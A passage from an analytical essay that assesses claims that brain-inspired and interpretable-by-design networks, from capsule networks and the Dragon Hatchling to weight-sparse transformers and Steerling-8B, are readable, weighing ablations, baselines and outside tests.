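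### Outside the company

Other people have trained the Dragon Hatchling. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) describes a model with 25.3 million parameters that learned from 100 million bytes of Polish text. Its loss fell from 5.6 to 1.41, meaning its uncertainty about the next byte shrank from about 256 equally likely options to about four, and it wrote grammatically plausible sentences. This confirms that the published architecture learns language, but does not test the comparison with transformers or the claim about synapses. CodeSOTA also warns that a sparse neuron or synapse explains something only after careful validation.

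On the Hugging Face page for *The Dragon Hatchling*, a developer who adapted the design to images reports 79.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against about 74% for a small vision transformer. The researchers wrote on the same page that they planned to release notebooks with their synapse experiments. As of December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication of those experiments.

Pathway's later work is harder to inspect. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a descendant with 150 million parameters that solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, which require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. It solved 29.5% of the public evaluation puzzles with two attempts each, at a computing cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. Pathway keeps the model's dimensions and exact update rules secret. Two of the paper's co-authors, who work outside Pathway and had no access to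 the weights, carried out the "independent" audit that reproduced the score.

The model also reasons without writing out its steps, so it leaves no text for people to read, as a language model does when it works through a problem. The paper studies the model from outside, by varying the puzzles. The model could sort up to five bars by height almost perfectly but managed only 1 of 24 cases with eight bars. This is useful to know, but a tester could learn the same thing about any closed system.

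### Whether the brain-like part made the difference

The clearest test of a recent brain-inspired design concerned performance. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) attributes a 27-million-parameter network's success on ARC puzzles to a brain-like hierarchy, in which a slow module plans and a fast one works out details. The paper made no strong claim that the network was transparent. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed that the network performed well for its size, scoring 32% on hidden puzzles against the 41% reported on public ones. When the testers replaced only the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about five points, although nobody had tuned the transformer and it used less computation. An outer loop that feeds the network's answer back in for improvement mattered far more. Allowing one such refinement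 during training added 13 points. The loop could also be called brain-like, since brains use a lot of feedback, but the paper had given much of the credit to the hierarchy. According to ARC Prize, a later network with no hierarchy and about 7 million parameters reached roughly 45%.

The driving network has not had an equally clear test. The researchers compared it with other recurrent networks behind similar convolutional layers, and plotted the activity of those networks on the road as well. But Grosu's claim of better interpretability compares it with much larger systems, and 19 neurons of any kind are easier to inspect than thousands. A defender could plausibly reply that liquid neurons make such a small network possible, because each one does more than an ordinary neuron. One could test this by shrinking an ordinary recurrent network until it can no longer keep the car in its lane. If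 it still drives well with 19 neurons and 253 connections, the driving network's readability comes from its small size rather than its worm-inspired design.

For the Dragon Hatchling, Kosowski and colleagues attribute the sparse activity and readable synapses mainly to the combination of a very large number of neurons, linear attention among them, and an activation function that sets negative values to zero. These engineering choices all exist in networks with no brain analogy, and the paper cites a transformer in which only 8% of neurons are active. No experiment tests whether the currency synapse still appears when one of these features is removed. There is also no baseline transformer trained on the same parliamentary transcripts, searched in the same way for a neuron that responds to currencies, and tested on the same 100 sentences. Ye and colleagues found recognizable concepts in the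 built-in memories of ordinary language models, so a transformer may well have such a neuron. At the model sizes Pathway used, the comparison would take little compute.

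## Why the claims were believed and why they outlasted the tests

Designers seldom explain why a brain-like network should be readable, but the argument seems to be that the brain works with meaningful parts, the network copies the brain, and so the network's parts should be meaningful too. Both premises are partly true, which helps explain the argument's appeal, but they don't support the conclusion.

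### Whether a brain-like system reveals its parts

Neuroscientists have found cells that respond to recognizable things, such as edges. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much such findings explain by applying the usual methods of neuroscience to a system that people already understand. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. They had its complete wiring diagram and could record all 3,510 transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

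They removed the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to brain areas. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each mattered for only some of the games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that those games happened to depend on, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors.

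Recording the transistors was just as misleading. A few transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording show was directly involved in setting it. They also tested whether past activity in one region helped predict activity in another. The test correctly linked the registers, which hold numbers, to the accumulator, where results collect. But it also wrongly linked two independent parts of the decoder, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

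The chip has meaningful parts, which engineering students learn about. The experiment therefore shows that standard methods can fail to reveal a system's meaningful parts even when researchers have all the data. It doesn't show that the brain lacks such parts. The meaningful unit may also be a group of transistors rather than a single one. Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing from chips to brains, and they note that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been running a narrower task, such as repeating one arithmetic operation.

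Much of the evidence for readable neurons in brain-inspired networks resembles the brightness result. Researchers who built the 19-neuron driving network plotted each neuron's activity along the road, and Pathway found a synapse that grew stronger when the text mentioned currencies. Either pattern could be a side effect of the neuron or synapse doing some other job. The chip also shows the limits of ablation. If silencing a neuron makes the car leave the road, the network needs that neuron to drive. To find out what the neuron computes, researchers would still need tests that vary one thing at a time, such as the sharpness of a bend.

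### What a copy of the brain would copy

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) distinguishes the rules by which a network learns from what it has learned. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and people understand those lines well, but the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can use them to explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

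Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difference to compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for Go. Recognizing objects also depends on countless facts about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. No short rule generates such facts, so a network has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording say that researchers can't readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters, and that even the compressed versions are not readable.

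Brain-inspired designs mostly borrow compact features of the brain, such as a rule for sending spikes, a local learning rule or the order of the layers. People want to understand the learned part, which comes from the data. A network could copy the brain's learning rule perfectly and still learn millions of unlabelled details. In practice, the designs also copy the brain selectively. The capsule networks learned by backpropagation, and a program drew the driving network's individual connections at random.

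Researchers have learned more about trained networks since 2019. For example, they have found readable memories in ordinary language models. They can measure and alter everything inside these models, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little agreement on a framework.

Defenders of brain-inspired design can reasonably reply that a structure borrowed from the brain can make a network easier to read even if the brain is opaque. Lillicrap and Kording concede that brains may be strongly modular, nearly linear or very noisy, any of which could make them easier to understand than artificial networks. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015), for example, describes a linear network of 5,000 neurons whose connections combine only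 a few patterns. The network's activity therefore stays within six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to describe its state.

Krotov and Hopfield made their network's memories readable by raising the power n, and capsule outputs became easier to interpret with squashing and a decoder that received only one class's output. Both benefits came from specific features that engineers can also add to an ordinary network and test there. The brain is a reasonable place to look for such features, but finding a feature there is not evidence that it makes a network readable.

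### Capsule papers since 2025

Recent papers still describe capsule networks as interpretable, often as a reason to use them rather than a claim to test. In *Self-Supervised Learning for Pre-training Capsule Networks*, El-Shimy, Zantout and colleagues (2025) write that capsule networks are valued for their "inherent interpretability". They trained a capsule network to sort images of colon polyps into three types and compared four ways of setting its initial weights. They measured accuracy and related scores, but not interpretability, and didn't include an ordinary network for comparison.

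The best version classified 40% of the 333 test images correctly. Always naming the most common type would have scored 38%. The reported improvement of 5.26% is the relative increase from 38% to 40%, or about seven images. Another version has exactly the scores that a network giving the same answer every time would get. The study was about initial weights, so it didn't need to test interpretability, but without such a test it can't count as support for the claim.

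*Capsule Network–Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources* (Tavakoli, Chandra and Bravo, 2025) did test whether routing helps. Its system predicts which of about 14,000 Dutch mortgages will run into trouble, using financial news, the tone of that news and elevation maps. The system's AUROC was 0.692, where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.663 when a plain average replaced routing, to 0.648 with an ordinary layer that had the same number of parameters, and to 0.668 when the three sources were simply joined together. This proper ablation supports a modest benefit of routing for prediction.

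The evidence for interpretability is much weaker. It consists mainly of heat maps made with Grad-CAM, a post-hoc tool that also works on ordinary image networks, including one the researchers tried it on. The maps highlighted areas near main streets. The researchers took this as a sign of desirable, low-risk neighbourhoods but didn't test that reading, and they acknowledge that they used no quantitative measure of interpretability. The system also outputs the weight it gives each source. This could be useful, but a separate gate after the capsules computes the weights, and an ordinary network could have such a gate.

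Tavakoli and colleagues state that their capsules don't represent parts and wholes. That is sensible for news and maps, but the parse tree of parts and wholes was the original reason to expect capsules to be readable, so the claim that they are readable has persisted without its original justification. They also suggest that routing makes the system robust by suppressing noisy signals. They tested the system on later mortgages, where it scored 0.674, but did not report a test with added noise.

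*Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (Mohr and Frochte, 2026) cites a series of studies in which capsules beat baseline convolutional networks. It adds that capsules could potentially explain decisions where saliency maps fall short. That second claim is fairly hedged, but after the 2021 comparisons with stronger baselines, a list of studies favoring capsules needs to describe the baselines they used.

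### Transparency by matching parts to explanations

The most ambitious recent claim concerns Bayesian confidence propagation neural networks, a family that dates from 1989. Their neurons, called minicolumns, form groups called hypercolumns, both named after structures in the cortex. The minicolumns in a group stand for alternative values of one attribute, and their activations add up to one. *Native Explainability for Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Networks* (Makridis, Fatouros and colleagues, 2026) calls these networks "inherently transparent". It matches their parts to established types of explanation and gives formulas for sixteen explanations that a user could compute from a trained network.

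One formula splits the support for a minicolumn into contributions from the input groups:

s = b + Σᵢ φᵢ,

where b is the minicolumn's starting support and φᵢ is the evidence from input group i. In an invented financial example, volatility adds 1.8 to the support for a crash and trading volume subtracts 0.3. Because these are logarithms, 1.8 corresponds to multiplying the support by about six. The split is exact and easy to read, but an ordinary neuron also adds up weighted inputs, so its sum splits just as exactly. What the Bayesian network adds is a clearer meaning for the numbers, as evidence for and against.

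Makridis and colleagues say that the contributions also chain exactly through several layers, but competition within each group is not additive. Suppose two pieces of evidence each add 2 to a minicolumn's support, and its only competitor has support 0. With a softmax, the minicolumn's activation is 0.98. Removing either piece lowers it by 0.10, but removing both lowers it by 0.48. Crediting the two pieces for the activation passed to the next layer therefore requires a convention for dividing the remaining 0.28 between them, and different conventions give different explanations.

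The paper also treats the network's settings as an explanation. On this view, a designer could declare five groups for volatility, volume, momentum, spread and sentiment, and a compliance officer could then certify what the model can represent before seeing any weights. This works for input groups, because the designer decides what goes into them. But a hidden group learns its role from the data, so a group named "volatility" may not track volatility. The researchers propose useful checks, such as testing whether the minicolumns in a group have learned different weights, but report no results from them.

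Their robustness claim has a similar gap. They define a radius as the smallest change to the input that would alter a group's winner, and say that an input with large radii is provably robust. This is true by definition, and the same is true of any classifier when an input is far from its decision boundary. Someone still has to show that a trained network has large radii.

Makridis and colleagues report no measurements from a trained network and describe their example values as illustrative. They leave tests of faithfulness, comparisons with standard methods and user studies to future work. Until that work is done, the claim that these networks are "inherently transparent" is a hypothesis.

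### Habits that let weak claims through

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) criticizes papers across machine learning that present speculation as explanation, don't identify what caused an improvement, use mathematics to impress, or choose words that suggest more than the evidence supports. One of its examples is batch normalization, a training technique. The paper that introduced the technique explained its success with a loosely defined idea, "internal covariate shift". Another paper then presented this explanation as well known, and later work suggested that it may be wrong. The claim that capsules are interpretable has spread in much the same way, with new papers citing old ones for a property that the old ones had not measured.

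Loose wording makes this easier. Lipton and Steinhardt list "interpretability" among words that carry several meanings at once. For capsules it meant a parse tree in 2017, and by 2025 it could mean heat maps and a weight for each source of data. Lipton and Steinhardt also note that journalists like comparisons with the brain and that media coverage sometimes attracts investors, which gives researchers a reason to keep the biological language. They don't want to ban such language, and they praise the paper that introduced dropout, a training technique, for confining its comparison with sexual reproduction to a section labelled as motivation.

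Several more specific habits recur in the history of brain-inspired networks:

- **Weak baselines.** The 2017 capsule network's lead on distorted digits disappeared against an ordinary network with global average pooling.
- **Missing code.** Hinton and colleagues released none for matrix capsules, and several public versions then got the competition between parent capsules wrong.
- **Small datasets.** Links between capsules changed from image to image on handwritten digits but hardly at all on CIFAR-10.
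- **Weak attacks.** Adversarially trained spiking networks looked far more robust under the customary attack than under a set of nineteen.
- **Credit without a sufficient ablation.** The Hierarchical Reasoning Model owed much less to its brain-like hierarchy than its designers had suggested.

All of these habits also occur outside brain-inspired work. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study of language models that traced a series of published improvements to better tuning rather than new architecture. They also discuss the 2012 paper that made deep networks famous on ImageNet, which combined several techniques without ablations. Some of the techniques later proved unnecessary, but they argue that waiting for ablations might not have been worthwhile because the result was so large and the experiments took so much computation. This is a good defence of publishing such a breakthrough early, but not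 of skipping an ablation on handwritten digits, which takes little computation, or of repeating a claim years after others have tested it.

### The hardware lottery

A rival explanation for the failure of capsules is that they never had a fair chance. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Its main example is deep learning. Most of the ingredients existed by the late 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at multiplying large matrices, so the results neural networks had achieved by 1995 were a poor guide to their potential. Progress came when researchers borrowed graphics processors (GPUs) from video games. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to learn to recognize cats, and a year later another team did the same with two cores and four GPUs.

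Capsules may instead have been held back by the hardware. GPUs are fastest when they multiply a few large matrices. The 2017 network computes 11,520 small votes for each digit image, one for each pair of primary and digit capsules, and then runs its routing rounds in sequence. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) argue that hardware and compilers are now so specialized for a few large operations that new kinds of model are hard to explore. Hooker reports that their capsules ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe a capsule model that needed about a quarter of the arithmetic of a convolutional network and a sixteenth of the parameters, yet ran much more slowly and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes.

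The problem has lasted. El-Shimy and colleagues complain that most software frameworks still lack built-in capsules, and memory limits forced them to train on eight images at a time. Engineers have designed special hardware. *NASCaps* (2020) describes one platform, CapsAcc, and *DESCNet* (2020) cites several related designs. But a research design is far from a product that any laboratory can buy, and Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million.

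This explains some of the record well. It is a good reason not to read much into capsule networks' low ImageNet scores, since few people had the resources to train and tune large ones. It may also apply to Liquid AI's search, which dropped the liquid blocks partly on the basis of speed on an existing phone and laptop. Predictive coding might likewise run much more efficiently on analog chips whose circuits physically settle into a solution.

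But many of the failures appeared in small networks that ran without difficulty. Removing routing raised accuracy on distorted digits, and a faster chip would not have changed the scores. The vote attack, the capsules that stopped responding and the routes that barely changed were all visible on small images. Hardware is even less relevant to the claims about transparency, because the error units of a standard predictive coding classifier settle at zero after training, whatever chip it runs on.

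A weaker form of the hardware argument is still defensible. If capsules had taken little compute to train, more people would have worked on them, and somebody might have found a version that fulfilled the promises. Matrix capsules came close to the ordinary network on distorted digits. Hooker says it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and she takes no position on whether capsules are the future. The hardware lottery is a reason to keep an open mind about designs that were impractical to try, but not about claims that failed on the networks people built.

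### Whether publication bias plays a part

Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones, could also have helped the claims last. A list of experiments made before they were run would provide direct evidence by showing which results were never published. Without one, a survey could collect every published comparison between a brain-inspired network and an ordinary one, and record who ran it, how strong the baseline was and which network won. It would be suspicious if small studies reported much larger benefits than large ones, or if designers' networks nearly always won in the designers' own comparisons but outsiders got different results on the same task. In the second case, though, designers may simply tune their own networks better.

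None of the re-tests and reviews described so far shows how many failures went unpublished. The re-tests of nine or thirteen defences at a time started from published papers, so they show that published claims were too high but give no information about unpublished ones. Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples to illustrate a pattern and call their own account of its causes speculative. A 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on machine learning for fluid equations, cited in *pAI/MSc* (2026), offers a model to follow. Its title attributes excessive optimism to weak baselines and reporting biases. Negative results about brain-inspired networks are sometimes published, even by the designers' own companies, as when Liquid AI reported that its search had rejected liquid blocks. Such cases rule out complete suppression, but they don't show how many other failures stayed unpublished.

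## Interpretable-by-design language models and what the record implies for them

The newest attempts to build interpretable language models mostly aim for transparency directly, without drawing on the brain. OpenAI published its weight-sparse transformers in November 2025, and Guide Labs released its Steerling-8B model in February 2026. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for building models this way, but she was writing about much simpler models.

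### Rudin's argument and the data behind it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people making decisions in criminal justice and healthcare should use models they can read, not black boxes with explanations attached. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that approximates the black box. Unless the second model matches the black box perfectly, which would make the black box unnecessary, it is sometimes wrong and users can't tell when.

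A model built to explain another system can also match its outputs while using different information. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can match the scores of a tool that doesn't.

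Her alternative was a list of three rules that an algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Anyone can apply it by hand, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

Rudin called the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. A language model receives tokens, whose meaning depends on the tokens around them, and nobody has a short list of features that could replace them. No interpretable language model performs as well as the best ordinary ones. Rudin's proposed rule would ban a black box only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, so it would not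 yet ban ordinary language models. Her warning that explanations of a black box can be unfaithful to what it computes applies fully to these models.

### Transformers with most of their weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others. Single neurons are hard to interpret, possibly because the network packs many concepts into overlapping groups of neurons, a hypothesis known as superposition. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage superposition by leaving each neuron only a few connections. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They raised the share of zeros during training until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

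The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used a pruning program to search for the smallest set of parts that could do the task. The program froze every other part at its average activity, so it no longer responded to the input. The remaining parts had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. These parts and the nonzero weights between them form a circuit, and the number of weights in it is the paper's main measure of readability.

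Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Most brain-inspired work lacked a matched baseline like this. Because a small circuit can still be hard to understand, the researchers also chose three that looked simple and worked through them by hand, spending about a day on each.

### A circuit with nine connections

The circuit that closes quotations has 12 nodes (neurons, or numbers that a layer reads or writes) and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it shows where the mark is. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it shows which kind was used. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The head's query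 is always positive at the last token, so the head puts most of its weight on the opening mark and copies the kind to the end of the text, where it raises the score of the matching closing mark.

In an example with invented numbers, the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. The attention weight on the mark is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 20), or about 0.88. If the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.88 or −0.88, and the sign determines the answer.

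Gao and colleagues found that a circuit could still do its task with the rest of the network frozen, and that performance on the task collapsed when they removed only the circuit. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the quotation task uses nine of them, so the same components may also help with other tasks.

A second circuit was a harder test of the researchers' understanding. It determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and comparing the average with a threshold. The researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly because length dilutes the average. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The complete model often did make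 this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting errors on new inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than a plot of when neurons are active.

### What sparsity costs

For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, in training and in use. Better software might narrow the gap, and part of it may exist because current hardware suits ordinary networks better. Still, the researchers expect that such networks will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones, and they call training a frontier model this way infeasible.

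*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* suggests using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activity into that of an existing four-layer model. When they switched the sparse model's signal from double to single quotation marks and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. OpenAI's forum announcement of the paper called the work "a very ambitious bet" and a complement to post-hoc analysis.

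The main follow-up so far, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), compares single weights in sparse and ordinary models, including one with 70 million parameters. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary models. This supports the original claim at the level of individual weights, but again only in small networks. When *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, its abstract still described scaling as a challenge.

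### Steerling-8B and its named concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents the 8.4-billion-parameter model of the same name as the first that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts a person can understand, and to the training data. Most of the model is a fairly standard transformer that fills in masked tokens a block at a time. The new part, the concept module, sits just before the final layer.

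For each token, the transformer produces a vector h. An ordinary final layer would multiply h by a vector W for each possible output token to get that token's score. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts, such as "Risk and Danger", and u is a similar sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model learns without names. The residual ε is whatever is left. Because the final layer only multiplies and adds, the score splits in the same way:

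score = k·W + u·W + ε·W.

According to the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the named concepts got their meaning from labelled text. Software labelled over a trillion tokens with concepts, and training pushed each unit to become active in passages with its label. The company also tested the labels on people, which few designers of brain-inspired networks had done. Given only the words most associated with a concept, people rated the company's label 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for labels that other people had written. These ratings show that the names suit the text, but they don't test whether the units inside the model match their names. To test that, a language model rated how well the tokens each unit promotes match its name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

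The split is exact, but that is weak evidence of understanding. Because ε is defined as h − k − u, the three parts would add up to h even if k were a random vector. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) diagrams the design and also classes it as a residual model. The important question is therefore how much of the answer depends on ε.

Guide Labs first put the concepts' share of the output at over 84%, and the technical report puts it at 87.6%, which leaves about an eighth for ε. But this measure counts both named and unnamed concepts, and it ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If the named concepts (k) add 4 to a score, the unnamed concepts (u) subtract 4 and ε adds 1, the concepts' share is 8/9, or 89%, even though they cancel out and the net score comes entirely from ε. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* therefore overstates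 the module's effect when it says that the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts".

A better test is to remove ε. Guide Labs reports that removing it from the finished model had little effect on several benchmarks. But a smaller model trained without ε levelled off at about 31% accuracy in choosing the right ending for a passage, compared with 36% with ε and 25% for guessing. The company therefore kept ε.

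The technical report states that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". The concept module explains the last step, but the transformer that computes h remains uninterpreted.

### How it compares with ordinary models

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but behind Llama 3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The result is respectable given that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, but all four were old by 2026.

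Guide Labs also ran a fairer comparison, training small models with and without the concept module on the same data. The module worsened performance by a small amount that stayed fixed as computation increased. This is encouraging, although the largest of these runs used only about 1/250 of the computation that went into Steerling-8B. The module also makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Guide Labs's report acknowledges that this handicaps the smallest interpretable models most, which makes the trend look better.

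### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a unit carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose a unit called "sports" has an activation of 0.9 for men's football and 0.8 for women's. The model can then use the unit to tell the two apart. The calculated contribution of "sports" to an answer would still be correct, but a reader would not learn that gender had affected the answer. One could test for this by checking whether the unit's activation predicts the players' gender among texts about sports.

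Training tends to cause leakage because it rewards any information that helps predict the text, wherever the model stores it. Guide Labs reduced the risk during pretraining by often replacing the units' activations with the correct labels, which leaves no room for extra information. It phased this out in the last stage of training because the model has to work without correct labels when it is in use. The company also measures overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but this would not detect information about gender hidden in the sports unit.

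A forum post about *Steerling-8B* raises the related worry that training units to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. Researchers can test this by changing a concept and checking whether the text changes as the concept's name suggests. When Guide Labs tried this on a late version from pretraining, the model did not respond reliably, although its units had been trained to recognize concepts. Some rarer concepts stayed inactive however strongly the researchers tried to activate them. The company then trained the model specifically to respond to such changes, and the combined score for showing the concept and writing well rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the earlier version.

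### A test on medical emergencies

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, independently tested Steerling-8B on 400 short medical cases. Of these, 144 involved a hazard that needed action, and the model recognized 51 of those hazards. They then tried to correct its mistakes by changing the 20 concepts whose activity differed most between recognized and missed hazards. On the doctor-written cases, the best of their main settings corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had recognized before. Changing random concepts corrected 26 and made the model miss 29, which was not significantly different from the results of the targeted changes.

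These numbers look close to chance. The model had recognized 36% of the hazards in the doctors' cases. If every answer had been redrawn with a 36% chance of being correct, about 36% of the misses would have become correct and 64% of the correct answers would have become misses. The random concepts produced similar rates, 31% and 62%. Basu and colleagues generated the original answers by random sampling, so some would probably have changed without any intervention.

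The test was also difficult for Steerling. Guide Labs had released a base model, which isn't trained to follow instructions such as those for sorting patients. The paper describes all 33,732 named concepts as medical, but only about 8% are. The test is therefore good evidence that the concepts don't yet give a doctor reliable control, but weaker evidence about tasks closer to the model's training.

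### Reading ordinary models after training

Post-hoc interpretation has the advantage of working on the models people actually use. By 2024, researchers had used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a leading model. In 2025 Anthropic traced the steps behind particular answers from its production models. The method replaces parts of the network with more readable substitutes, then maps which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer. No model built to be readable is as capable as these, so nobody has come close to explaining a leading model's answers that way.

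Gao and colleagues note that this kind of tracing doesn't fully explain why attention goes where it does, and that the general connections between features are so noisy that each prompt needs a separate analysis to give a clear picture. Tracing can therefore suggest why a model gave one answer without providing a rule for the next. The features themselves may also be partly arbitrary. The technical report on Steerling cites work from 2026 in which sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features, and random ones matched trained ones on some tests. Guide Labs has an interest in this criticism, since its chief executive, Adebayo, argues in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) that reverse engineering has failed to produce systems people can reliably steer. But the criticism fits Ye and colleagues' finding that an untrained model did nearly as well as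 a trained one at detecting properties of text.

Basu and colleagues tried several post-hoc methods on the same medical cases, using an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The model's answers identified 45% of the hazards, but a simple classifier trained on its internal activity separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. They concluded that the model contained the information needed to identify the hazards but did not use it in its answers. The real gap may be smaller, because doctors had written 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were messages from real patients. A classifier that only recognized which cases doctors had written would have an AUROC of about 83%.

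Their best post-hoc intervention pushed the model's activity in the direction that separated recognized hazards from missed ones. It corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost only 4 of 65 correct answers, clearly outperforming Steerling's built-in concepts. Changing the features of a sparse autoencoder had no effect, but the researchers had trained it on only these 400 cases, which is very little text for the purpose. No method they tried reliably corrected a model's mistakes. The tests used a model with 7 billion parameters, so it is unknown how the methods would do on a frontier model.

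### Whether past failures predict new ones

The history of brain-inspired networks suggests a simple argument against weight-sparse transformers and Steerling-8B. Designers have repeatedly promised that a network's design would make it interpretable, and most of these promises failed when tested. The designers of the new models make the same sort of promise, so it will probably fail too.

Earlier promises of reliability failed more often than promises of transparency. Attackers could settle whether a network was robust, and they usually showed that it was much less robust than its designers had said. Among the transparency claims, those about the parse trees of capsule networks and the error units of standard predictive coding classifiers clearly failed, but the prototypes in dense associative memories were readable for handwritten digits. Nobody has yet compared the driving network with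 an equally small ordinary one, or repeated the Dragon Hatchling's synapse experiments, so those claims remain untested.

The record also has too few cases to give reliable odds. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt succeeds as (s + 1) / (n + 2), after s successes in n attempts. If we count six families of design as six failures, the chance is 1/8. Counting one of them as a success doubles it to 1/4. The rule assumes that the attempts are alike, but these differed in purpose. Hopfield wanted a memory, predictive coding began as a theory of vision, and engineers valued spiking networks mainly for saving energy. Designers often hoped for readability as a side effect, so its absence is weak evidence about designs that aim for it directly.

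The comparison with today's designs is only partly fair, because Gao and colleagues and Guide Labs both measure readability with numbers, compare their models with ordinary ones and publish the trained weights. But they chose their own measures, and the evidence is still thinnest for large models. That is a concern because capsule networks' results on digits did not hold for photographs. By contrast, Guide Labs reports that all four of its readability measures improved as computation increased. That would be an important difference if it lasted, but training directly rewarded most of what those measures track.

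The record is therefore a reason to doubt broad promises more than narrow findings. The 16-fold difference in circuit size was measured in small models on simple tasks, and it may well hold up. But Steerling's design already conflicts with the promise that every prediction passes through concepts people can understand.

### Questions for a new design

The earlier cases are more useful for deciding what to check than for calculating odds. These questions would have exposed the weak points in most of the claims:

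1. **How much of the computation happens outside the readable part?** In the driving network, nearly all the parameters lay outside it.
2. **Does an ordinary network do as well on the same measure of readability?** The readable numbers in capsule networks turned out not to need routing.
3. **Does changing a part alter the output as its name predicts, and by more than changing a random part?** Steerling's concepts did not pass this test on the medical cases.
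4. **What else does the part carry?** A unit can respond to sports and still contain information about gender.
5. **Can a person use the explanation to predict behaviour on new inputs?** The bracket circuit passed, and most of the other designs never faced such a test.
6. **Does readability survive larger models and harder data?** For weight-sparse transformers, this is still the main open problem.
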